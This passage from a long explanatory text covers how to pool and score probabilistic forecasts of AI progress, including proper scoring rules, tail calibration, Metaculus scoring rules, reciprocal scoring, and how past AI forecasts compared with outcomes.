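But human forecasters tend to be overprecise, and the extra width from averaging probabilities may offset some of that. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that averaging the quantiles of overprecise forecasters can produce an overprecise combined forecast, and proposes a compromise between the two methods. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022), however, cites work by Busetti in which averaging quantiles did better when individual forecasts had large biases. Most applications still average probabilities, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026).

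None of this settles how to treat a possible jump. Calibration results describe performance over many forecasts, and a pool could do well on them even if it always flattened the second peak in its members' distributions. If one expert in ten has good reason to expect a jump, averaging the probabilities still gives that expert's view a tenth of the weight. Averaging is therefore the safer default for tail questions, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a consensus.

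### Why not average the best guesses

Averaging probabilities also limits the influence of any one forecaster, which averaging best guesses does not do. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) collected 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels and expressed each error as a multiple of the true value. The running average of these errors never stabilized, because larger and larger errors kept appearing.

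A comparison of 49 expert panels shows how much the pooling method can matter. Averaging the experts' medians gave an average error of 1,472 times the true value. Averaging their probabilities instead, and taking the median of the pooled curve, lowered the average error to 3.8 times the true value. Weighting the experts by their performance on test questions reduced it to 2.2 times.

The figure of 1,472 is partly due to the measure, since an error expressed as a multiple of the true value becomes very large when that value is close to zero. One averaged forecast of a tiny quantity was off by eight orders of magnitude. Cooke therefore repeated part of the analysis without true values below 0.1, and the average error still kept growing. More seriously, the comparison leaves out the median of the experts' medians, which is also little affected by wild guesses. The evidence against averaging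 best guesses is strong, but it does not show that averaging probabilities beats every alternative.

In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) reports that larger panels made averaged best guesses worse but improved statistical accuracy when the experts supplied distributions. Both relationships were weak in the 2025 data. Averaging quantiles in hours has the same problem as averaging best guesses, because one expert's enormous 95% quantile can dominate the average.

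*Fat Tails in Human Judgment* suggests taking the midpoint between the mean and the median when a survey collected only best guesses. If nine people say 4 hours and one says 32, the mean is 6.8 and the median is 4, so the midpoint is 5.4 hours. This limits the outlier's influence, but it can't give the probability of a jump if nobody was asked for it.

### Telling disagreement from doubt

The pooled curve in the running example could come from nine people who rule out a jump and one who is sure of it, or from ten people who each give it a 10% chance. Readers need to know which, because the first group could try to resolve its disagreement by comparing reasons, while the second already agrees and only new evidence can reduce its uncertainty.

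The variance of the pooled curve separates the two:

total variance = average variance of the individual curves + variance of the individual means

In log hours, the divided panel has a total variance of 0.66. Uncertainty within each forecaster accounts for 0.27 of this, and disagreement between forecasters accounts for 0.39, or 59%. The ten people who share the same belief have the same total variance, but all of it comes from uncertainty within each forecaster.

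Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of split to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Across questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. The balance varied somewhat by question. Disagreement accounted for 47% of the variation in forecasts of robotaxis' share of US ride-hailing trips, and 59% in forecasts of the share of 2027 revenue from new drugs that would come from drugs discovered with AI.

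A summary of the typical expert's forecast leaves out disagreement between experts. When asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, experts gave a median 25th percentile of 9% and a median 75th percentile of 28%. The pooled distribution, which includes that disagreement, was wider, with a 25th percentile of 7.3% and a 75th percentile of 34.6%.

The even split is weaker evidence about the tails, because the panel gave only 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles and the rest of each curve came from fitting. In the running example, a lognormal fitted to the quartiles has a variance of 0.33, half the true variance. If the fit missed a similar tail for every expert on the panel and the disagreement stayed the same, the share of variation within forecasters would be about 66% instead of 49%. The real effect is probably smaller, since the answers to many of the panel's questions are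 percentages, which can't run far beyond the stated quantiles.

Graphs can hide disagreement too. Earlier plots of the AI researchers' survey shaded a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. That band is narrow because the survey had so many respondents, but it shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of individual forecasts. His pooled estimate, which combines the questions about tasks and occupations, gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, and the middle half of forecasts for that date ranges from 1% to 60%. Some of that spread arises because different researchers answered questions with different formats and wordings.

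## Scoring rules and what they can say about tails

A scoring rule grades a forecast distribution, which covers every possible value, against the single value that occurs. Organisers use these grades to rank forecasters, award prizes and compare formats, so the choice of rule affects what people report. The scores below are losses, so lower is better, except where Metaculus uses the opposite sign.

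### What makes a score proper

Let S(F, y) be the loss for a forecast F when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if, for a forecaster who believes G,

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every alternative F, when Y follows G

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when the outcome is drawn from a distribution G, only a forecast of G achieves the minimum expected score. Forecasters then have nothing to gain, on average, by reporting anything except what they believe.

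Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose an organiser pays forecasters the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The forecaster in the running example, who gives X a 5% chance of passing 32 hours, expects 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 for reporting 5% and 0.95 for reporting 0%, so they expect to earn more by leaving out the jump. Paying forecasters the density at the outcome creates the same problem for curves. According to *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), this rule rewards overprediction at the peaks of the forecaster's true distribution. In the running example, the forecaster would do best by putting all their probability near 3 hours.

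Strictly proper rules also reward knowledge. If one forecaster knows everything another does and more, and both make the best use of what they know, the better-informed one has the better expected score.

### Scores for thresholds and brackets

For a threshold question, let p be the stated probability and o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two standard scores are

Brier score = (p − o)²

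log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The Brier score is a squared error and never exceeds 1. The log score has no upper limit and depends on ratios between probabilities, so it is far more sensitive to small probabilities. The forecaster in the running example gives X a 5% chance of passing 32 hours, and the trend-only forecaster gives it 0.12%. If X does pass 32 hours, their Brier losses are 0.90 and 1.00, and their log losses are 3.0 and 6.7. If 5% is the correct probability, the trend-only forecaster's expected loss is 5% higher than the first forecaster's under the Brier score and 70% higher under the log score.

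In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend log scores for very unlikely events. They point out that a forecaster who gives an event zero probability can recover under the Brier score if it happens, but never under the log score, where the loss is infinite. Metaculus avoids infinite losses by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

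For a bracket question, the log score is minus the logarithm of the probability in the correct bracket. It ignores how the forecaster divided the rest. The ranked probability score takes the order of the brackets into account by adding up a Brier score at each boundary b:

ranked probability score = Σ (F(b) − o_b)², where o_b is 1 if y ≤ b and 0 otherwise

Suppose two forecasters each gave a 5% chance that X would pass 32 hours, and it does. The first put the remaining 95% between 16 and 32 hours, and the second put it below 4. Both have a log loss of 3.0. With boundaries at 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, their ranked probability scores are 0.9 and 3.6, because the first was wrong at one boundary and the second at all four. The ordinal Brier score that Zhu and colleagues used to compare formats works the same way. The organiser's choice of brackets affects this kind of score too, since every extra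 boundary in the tail gives the tail more weight.

### Scores for quantiles

A quantile question needs a different kind of score from a probability question. Suppose an organiser asks for the 95% quantile and applies the Brier score as if the forecaster had given a 95% chance that X would be at or below the stated value. The forecaster could answer a million hours. X would then be practically certain to fall below the stated value, and the loss would be 0.0025, compared with an expected loss of 0.0475 for the honest answer. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, shows that scores for probabilities generally fail in this way, because the best answer is always at one end of the scale.

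The pinball loss solves the problem. For a stated quantile q with probability τ, it is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is at or below q

Raising q slightly increases the pinball loss by 1 − τ per hour with probability F(q) and reduces it by τ per hour with probability 1 − F(q). The expected increase and reduction are equal where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile. The company choosing its level of defence faced the same calculation. If a shortfall costs nineteen times as much as an excess, its costs are proportional to the pinball loss for the 95% quantile.

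The interval score grades both ends of a range together. For a 90% range from l to u, it is

(u − l) + 20 × (distance by which y falls outside the range)

The score for a 90% range is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, multiplied by 2 divided by the probability the range leaves out. That probability is 0.1 here, so the multiplier is 20. The score also equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for the 5% and 95% quantiles, so forecasters get the best score on average by giving those two quantiles as the ends of the range.

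These results assume that forecasters want the best average score. Risk-averse forecasters may adjust their answers to avoid a large loss. Kiefer proposes a lottery that removes this motive. For the 95% quantile, the organiser draws a length at random, say between 0 and 200 hours. If the random length is above the forecaster's stated value, the forecaster wins a fixed prize when X turns out to be below that length. Otherwise, the forecaster gets a ticket with a 95% chance of the same prize. Because there is only one possible prize, forecasters want the best chance of winning it whatever their attitude to risk, and they get that chance by reporting their honest quantile. But the incentive to get the tail right is weak. In the running example, answering 11.3 hours instead of 32 lowers the chance of winning by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

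### Scores for whole curves

The log score for a curve is −ln f(y), where f is the density. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the ranked probability score with a boundary at every possible value:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome, so it has the same units as the outcome.

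The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the density at the outcome, while the CRPS also rewards probability placed near the outcome. If the outcome is 40 hours, a forecaster who was almost certain of 30 has a CRPS of about 10, and one who was almost certain of 4 has about 36. Under the log score both have enormous losses, and which is larger depends on exactly how little density each gave to a value they both considered practically impossible. Someone who will act on the forecast usually prefers 30 to 4, which is a reason to use the CRPS. The log score has the advantage when a forecast has two humps, because the distance between them doesn't affect the score.

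The table compares the forecaster in the running example with a no-jump forecaster, who reports only the trend branch. The last column assumes that the running example's forecast is correct.

| Score | Outcome of 4 hours: running example / no-jump | Outcome of 40 hours: running example / no-jump | Average advantage of the running example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log score | 1.72 / 1.61 | 6.6 / 14.5 | 0.6 |
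| CRPS in hours | 0.81 / 0.48 | 29.7 / 34.2 | 0.20 |
| CRPS in doublings | 0.21 / 0.17 | 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.02 |

Under the log score, allowing for a jump adds little to a forecaster's loss if no jump comes and reduces it substantially if one does. The running example gives the trend branch a weight of 0.9, so its density is never less than 0.9 times the no-jump density. Its log loss is therefore at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105, higher than the no-jump forecaster's. When a jump comes, it is about 8 lower. Under the CRPS in hours, the loss is 0.32 higher in the ordinary year and only 4.5 lower in the jump year, because both forecasters put most of their probability far below 40 hours.

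Changing the scale from hours to doublings adds the same amount to everybody's log score, so the gaps between forecasters stay the same. The change does alter the relative sizes of CRPS losses. The running example's loss at 40 hours is 37 times its loss at 4 hours when the scale is hours, and 12 times when it is doublings. An average of CRPS losses in hours therefore depends mostly on the years with long time horizons. In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) discuss this problem for rainfall, where the CRPS gives more weight to places with more variable weather. With AI forecasts, the weight differs between years. If the horizon grows eightfold in a few years, the same proportional error will produce a loss in hours eight times as large in the last year as in the first.

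Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe a scaled version of the CRPS that corrects for this:

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the error in units of the forecast's own spread, and the second stops forecasters from shrinking their error by claiming a huge spread. For time horizons, scoring in doublings is a simpler way to get much of the same benefit.

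### Why honesty about the tail usually looks bad

Suppose one forecaster reports a 95% quantile of 32 hours, as in the running example, and another reports 11.3 hours, the 95% quantile of a lognormal fitted to the example's quartiles.

| Outcome | Pinball loss for reporting 32 hours | Pinball loss for reporting 11.3 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| 40 hours | 7.6 | 27.3 |

If the running example is correct, the honest report's loss is about 0.5 lower on average. But its loss is lower only when X ends above 12.3 hours, which happens in about one year in ten. When X passes 32 hours, the loss is 19.7 lower. In nearly all the other years, it is 1.0 higher.

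Over a short track record, the wrong forecaster will therefore often score better. If every year followed the running example independently, the forecaster who reported 11.3 would have about a 64% chance of being ahead after five years and a 47% chance after ten. An organiser who dropped the worse performer after five years would usually drop the one who was right about the jump. On a scale of doublings, the four losses become 0.15, 0.07, 0.31 and 1.73. The swings are smaller, but the honest report still scores worse in about nine years out of ten.

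Winner-take-all prizes make this worse, because a proper score rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best average score. In a one-year contest between these two forecasters, the narrow report wins about 90% of the time. A large field reverses the incentive. Suppose 99 forecasters enter the running example's curve and one enters only the jump branch. Under the log score, that forecaster has a 12% chance of winning outright, because they win whenever X ends above about 10 hours. An honest report would have tied with the other 99, leaving them a 1% chance in a random draw. A winner-take-all prize can therefore encourage forecasters to ignore the tail or exaggerate it, depending on what the others report.

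### The forecaster's dilemma

After a sudden jump in AI capabilities, journalists and policymakers will look for the people who predicted it. But judging forecasts only by extreme outcomes rewards alarmism. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives examples from finance and seismology. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Higher courts later cleared the scientists and cut the official's sentence to two years.

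Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters. The first knew everything knowable in advance, the second knew only the long-run distribution, and the third had the first one's knowledge but always added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome to the forecast. Their average CRPS, where lower is better, was 0.46, 0.57 and 2.05 over all outcomes. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 0.96, 1.48 and 0.79, so the third forecaster scored best. The log score produced the same reversal. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the best forecaster can then predict the extremes too.

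If an organiser multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the best report becomes a density proportional to w(y) × g(y), where g(y) is the density the forecaster believes. Counting only years when the outcome is above 32 hours sets w to 1 above 32 and 0 below, so the best report puts all its probability above 32. In the running example, someone who always predicted the jump branch would beat the honest forecaster by ln 10, or about 2.3, in practically every year counted.

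The remedy is to weight the thresholds instead of the outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

When w is 1 above 32 hours and 0 below, this score adds up the Brier scores for every threshold above 32 hours. It counts every year, including those in which nothing happened, so it penalizes false alarms. In the simulation, the alarmist again scored worst under this kind of weighting, at 0.575 compared with 0.018 for the best forecaster.

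But that best forecaster beat the one who knew only the long-run distribution by just 0.001, and the running example shows a similar weakness. With a threshold of 32 hours, the honest forecaster has an expected loss of 1.46. The alarmist, who reports only the jump branch, does much worse at 4.3, but the no-jump forecaster, who omits a real 5% risk, scores 1.50, only 0.04 worse than the honest forecaster.

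The censored likelihood score, a weighted version of the log score, does better here. Its loss is −ln f(y) if the outcome y is above the 32-hour threshold and −ln F(32) if it is below. The honest forecaster then has a loss of 0.05 in an ordinary year. At an outcome of 40 hours, the honest forecaster's loss is still 6.6, compared with 14.5 for the no-jump forecaster.

Weighting a score toward the tail may not improve on the plain log score. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could distinguish a normal distribution from a heavier-tailed one. For thresholds far out in the tail, the plain log score was much more successful than the weighted ones. One reason comes from statistical theory. When one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares how probable each forecast made the whole set of outcomes, and the difference in total log scores measures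 this.

Some researchers want scores that penalise underestimates of catastrophic risk more than overestimates, because underestimates have worse consequences. Karger and colleagues oppose this, arguing that a skewed score would confuse forecasters and make their numbers less credible. They think policymakers should account for this difference in consequences afterwards, when they decide how to respond, as the company choosing its level of defence does.

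### Why no score can certify a tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under every proper score, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can come arbitrarily close to the best possible expected score.

Let G be the true distribution and let F have a heavier tail. Consider the mixture λF + (1 − λ)G, where λ is a small weight. However small λ is, far enough out the F part dominates, so the mixture has F's kind of tail. Now write S(A, B) for the average loss of forecast A when outcomes follow B. Brehmer and Strokorb show that for any proper score,

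S(λF + (1 − λ)G, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ / (1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does. The tail stays wrong while the penalty disappears.

Suppose the forecaster in the running example moves one millionth of the probability to a power law with an exponent of 0.75. The mean time horizon rises from 8.2 hours to infinity. The density falls by at most one part in a million at any value, so the log loss can't rise by more than about a millionth. A plan that depends on the mean would change completely, and no feasible number of scores would show whether the change was justified.

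Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that using several scoring rules at once doesn't avoid the result. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues think people have read too much into it. The same construction works for ordinary features such as the variance, which a tiny weight on an extreme distribution can change by any amount, yet people still score forecasts. A score can assess only the part of a distribution that the data have reached. If n outcomes are available and the disputed part has probability ε, nothing can settle the dispute while n × ε is small.

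Brehmer and Strokorb note that most users need a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, rather than the behaviour of the curve at infinity, and that scores can handle these better. The 95% quantile has a strictly proper score, so the theorem doesn't rule out testing the 32 hours in the running example. The obstacle is that there are too few outcomes. With five years of data and a 5% chance per year of passing 32 hours, n × ε is 0.25, and the chance that X never passes 32 hours is 77%.

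### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly instead of looking for a better score. They choose a high threshold t and ask two questions. Occurrence concerns whether outcomes pass t as often as the forecasts implied:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of passing t)

Severity concerns how far outcomes go once they have passed t. For each such outcome, the researcher calculates its position within the predicted tail,

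(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

which runs from 0 at the threshold to 1 at the extreme end. If the forecasts are right, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Positions bunched near 1 mean that the predicted tails are too light.

With a threshold of 16 hours, the forecaster in the running example predicts an 8.6% chance that the outcome will pass the threshold and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will also pass 36 hours. An outcome of 36 hours therefore has position 0.5. The trend-only forecaster predicts a 2.3% chance of passing 16 hours, and gives an outcome of 36 hours position 0.97. If the running example is correct, many independent questions like this one would give the trend-only forecaster an occurrence ratio of about 3.7 and a cluster of positions near 1. A researcher could then see that the trend-only forecast should give a higher chance of passing 16 hours and, within that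 chance, more weight to outcomes far above 16 hours.

Allen and colleagues tested the method on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts from 112 European weather stations. They compared two models, one based on the logistic curve and one on a curve designed for extremes. The logistic model had a CRPS about 1% better, so a conventional comparison would have slightly favoured it. But its tails were much too light, and it failed the tests of both occurrence and severity at 10 and 15 millimetres. The other model did far better, but it also failed the severity test at 5 and 10 millimetres.

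This approach needs a lot of data. Fifteen millimetres was roughly the 99.5th percentile of past rainfall, so a dataset of that size could be expected to contain about 400 days above that threshold. If each AI question had an 8.6% chance of an outcome above 16 hours, a researcher would need about 230 questions to expect even 20 such outcomes. The questions would also have to be largely independent, which AI questions seldom are.

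Newer work tries to correct miscalibrated tails as well as detect them. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) covers models that produce forecasts automatically. Training a model on a weighted score doesn't guarantee a calibrated tail, so the paper adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the score during training.

Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, correct forecasts after they are made, which could in principle work for human panels too. From past forecasts and outcomes, they learn one adjustment for the chance of passing a fixed threshold and another for the positions within the tail. They leave the relative probabilities below the threshold unchanged. Suppose events to which a panel gave 8.6% had happened 12% of the time. The method would raise the running example's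 chance of passing 16 hours from 8.6% to 12% and, with no adjustment within the tail, its chance of passing 32 hours from 5% to 7%. On eight standard datasets, the method improved calibration at the threshold overall, but with trade-offs in proper scores and general calibration. It also needs past outcomes above the threshold.

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, score only the largest observations in a sample, each divided by the largest value outside that group. As the sample grows, this cut-off moves further out, and the ratios increasingly reflect how heavy the tail is. This can distinguish tails that ordinary scores can't. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the score is proper for the tail of the forecast rather than the whole forecast. The theory assumes many independent observations from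 one distribution, such as the car-insurance claims on which Bladt and Øhlenschlæger tried it, and a yearly record of the best AI system's time horizon doesn't provide those.

### What Metaculus rewards

Metaculus derives all its scores from the log score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. On its scale, a flat curve across the question's range has a density of 1. The site adds 0.01 to every density to prevent extreme scores, and limits densities to about 35.

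The floor reduces the penalty for ignoring a tail. On a logarithmic range from 1 to 256 hours, with an outcome of 40 hours, the running example has a density of about 0.31 and the no-jump forecaster has 0.01, almost all of it from the floor. Their log scores differ by 3.4, but would differ by 7.9 without the floor. If the running example is correct, the floor cuts the average gain from including the jump from about 0.6 to less than 0.2. Including the jump still improves the average score, but the improvement is harder to detect over a short record.

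The ceiling can distort the tail in the opposite direction. If the running example's peak is too sharp to enter, as it is on an evenly spaced range from 0 to 400 hours, a forecaster gets the best expected score by flattening the peak and scaling up the rest of the curve in proportion. The curve would then show roughly a 10% chance of passing 32 hours, although the forecaster believes the chance is 5%.

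Metaculus scores an outcome beyond the range like a yes-or-no question, so forecasters have a reason to estimate the total probability outside the range accurately but no reason to think about how far a jump would go. If the range ended at 16 hours and the outcome fell beyond it, the forecaster in the running example would lose 2.5, and someone who expected a jump to reach 320 hours instead of 32 would lose 2.3.

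Timing affects the reward too. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the question's planned life and counts zero for the time after an early resolution. If a question runs for a year and AI passes the threshold at the end of March, a forecast that scored +60 until then ends up with +15. This rule is necessary, though it can seem unfair to people who saw the jump coming. Without it, forecasters could raise their expected scores by starting near 100%, because only a "yes" can resolve the question early, and lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached.

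In Metaculus tournaments, each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, which measures how much better they did than the other participants. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Squaring encourages people to answer every question early, but it also rewards gambling. A guaranteed total of 10 counts as 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 counts as 200 on average. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck then averages out. Luck might not average out in a tournament about AI progress. A forecaster who exaggerated the chance of a leap on every question would do badly in most years but take a large share of the prize if the leap came.

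### Questions that resolve decades away

A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, and the most important questions about AI may not be resolved for decades. For questions about dates, a researcher can score part of the distribution early. At the end of 2030, the researcher will know for each date up to then whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and can add up the Brier scores for those dates. This is a threshold-weighted CRPS with all the weight before 2031, and it is proper. But two forecasters who give the same probabilities for dates through 2030 will get the same score, even if one expects AGI in 2035 and the other expects it never to arrive.

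Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that won't resolve soon. The organiser randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and scores each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast. Feedback takes days instead of decades. The teams can't communicate, so if each expects the other to be searching for the truth, its best prediction is what a careful search would find. The rules have to block other strategies, such as collusion or agreeing on an obvious round number. The organiser can check the method by asking forecasters to predict both the outcome and the other team's median on questions that resolve soon.

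The evidence for reciprocal scoring so far is encouraging but limited. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper score, or no accuracy incentive. Participants under reciprocal scoring had to predict the forecasts of a separate group of superforecasters. They were slightly less accurate than those under the proper score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources. This shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate effort on questions with checkable answers, but not that the teams' shared view of a distant event is correct. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

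Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the other team's median, which can discourage them from revealing that they expect a jump. In the panel of ten with one dissenter, the median probability of passing 32 hours was 0.002%. If the other team has a similar mix, a member with excellent private reasons to expect a jump will score best by predicting a probability close to zero. A proper score based on the real outcome would eventually reward that person for dissenting.

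Karger and colleagues suggest a separate contest in which teams exchange explanations and earn credit when their explanations move the other team's forecasts closer to what happened. This could give the dissenter a reason to speak up, but only on questions that resolve soon enough to score.

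## How forecast distributions of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters have published distributions for AI progress since about 2019, and researchers can now compare some of them with events. The check takes the forecaster's cumulative distribution F and the value y that came true, and calculates

u = F(y)

The value u is the quantile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome fell. In the running example, an outcome of 6.5 hours gives u = 0.75 and an outcome of 32 hours gives u = 0.95. When a lower number means faster progress, as with dates, the researcher uses 1 − u so that a high value always means AI did better than forecasters expected.

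For a calibrated forecaster, the outcome falls at or below the quantile Q(p) with probability p, so u is at most 0.1 one time in ten. Over many questions, the values of u therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 means that forecasters underestimated the outcomes, and clusters at both ends mean that their distributions were too narrow.

An even spread doesn't prove that the forecasts were good, because underestimates on one kind of question can cancel overestimates on another. Looking only at resolved date questions can also make progress seem faster than it was, because questions heading for a late date are still open. By July 2021, seven AI questions on Metaculus that asked for a date had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. When the open questions are included, progress looks slower than forecast. Forecasters had given 11 of the site's 41 date questions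 at least a 25% chance of happening by then, which implies about six events or more, but only four had happened.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a prize tournament on forecasting AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, he checked where the outcome fell in the site's final combined forecast before the question closed.

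Over all 69 questions, the outcomes were spread evenly enough across the forecast distributions to pass the check, because errors in different categories cancelled out. The categories did not pass when checked separately. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, but chance could explain this.

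The pooled result is also weak evidence about tails. Prieto used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap at any quantile between the observed and expected shares of outcomes. With 69 outcomes, the test rejects an even spread only if that gap exceeds about 16 percentage points. The forecasts might still have passed if 14 outcomes had landed above the 95% quantile, where three or four would be expected.

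Prieto also found that when an outcome fell below the median forecast, it was more likely to fall below the 10% quantile than between the 10% and 50% quantiles. If the forecasts had been calibrated, only a fifth of those outcomes would have fallen below the 10% quantile, so the lower tails were far too thin. The biggest surprises involved computing power, economic indicators and the best scores on text and image benchmarks. Prieto did not think these surprises were near misses, in which a record-breaking paper happened to come out the day before the deadline.

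Forecasts on 16 earlier numeric Metaculus questions about AI showed the same overprecision more starkly. Eight outcomes suggested faster progress than forecasters expected and eight suggested slower progress, so there was no sign of bias in either direction. But only two of the 16 outcomes fell between the 25% and 75% quantiles, compared with the eight expected from calibrated forecasts. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasts would do that badly about once in 480 tries. Both of the outcomes within that range were counts of papers on a topic, which can be forecast largely by extending a straight trend line.

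In the tournament, the combined forecast had an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a flat curve across the question's range scores 0. About 70% of the forecasts beat that flat curve. The gap may mean that AI questions are harder or that they attracted less effort. It may also reflect the ranges that question writers chose, because a flat curve is easier to beat when the range is very wide. Scores did not get worse on questions that took longer to resolve or improve on questions with more forecasters.

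Metaculus published an analysis of 88 continuous AI questions in 2023, after a critic had called its forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions close to chance. With each question's range rescaled to 0–1, the community's forecast had a CRPS of 0.096, well below the 0.172 of a flat distribution (lower is better). Metaculus also calculates a second combined forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more extreme. That version did slightly worse, at 0.103, and the gap was wider under the log score. Metaculus attributed this to overconfidence. The community was already overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and making its forecasts more extreme increased the penalty for those errors.

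Nearly all of this evidence is old, and most of the tournament's questions fell due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after. Prieto points out that some questions also had little to do with AI. For example, some were about a list of the world's fastest computers, which mostly run numerical simulations, or about the number of new papers in a six-month period, which depends on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions are the most relevant to capability jumps, and on those, forecasters expected too little progress.

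### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

The 2022 tournament on existential risk also included short-range forecasts, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

A continuous distribution gives almost no probability to any exact score, so the useful quantity is the chance of a result at least as good as the real one. For a benchmark score, this is 1 − F(y). For a date, it is F(y), the chance that the event would happen by the date it actually did. If the institute's figures are read this way, they convert directly into quantiles.

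| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Quantile | Experts' probability | Quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 91% | 21.4% | 79% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 93% | 25% | 75% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 80% | 43.5% | 57% |
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 98% | 8.6% | 91% |

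All eight figures are above the median, so both groups underestimated progress. But the experts' three benchmark outcomes fell between their 57% and 79% quantiles, where a calibrated forecaster's outcomes often fall. Someone who had planned for progress up to the experts' 90% quantile would have been prepared for all three benchmark results, but the Olympiad result slightly exceeded that quantile. The superforecasters did worse, with three of the four outcomes beyond their 90% quantile and one beyond their 95% quantile.

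How damning that is depends on how far the four outcomes are separate events. If they were independent, a calibrated group would see all four land at or above the 80% quantile about once in 600 tries. If they always rose and fell together, it would happen one time in five. The truth is somewhere between, and probably nearer the second figure, because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all of these tests. If each pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then n outcomes carry about as much information on a group's average bias as

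n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, an illustrative value, four outcomes count as 1.6. A hundred would still count as slightly less than two. More benchmark questions with the same deadline hardly help, and what researchers need is more years.

These forecasters overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the experts' more accurate AI forecasts do not reflect greater skill overall.

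Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, on which both rules are hard to beat. That is a reason for caution in applying the result to AI, because a no-change forecast would have done very badly on the Olympiad, however well it did on nuclear weapons.

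### Two early results from the expert panel

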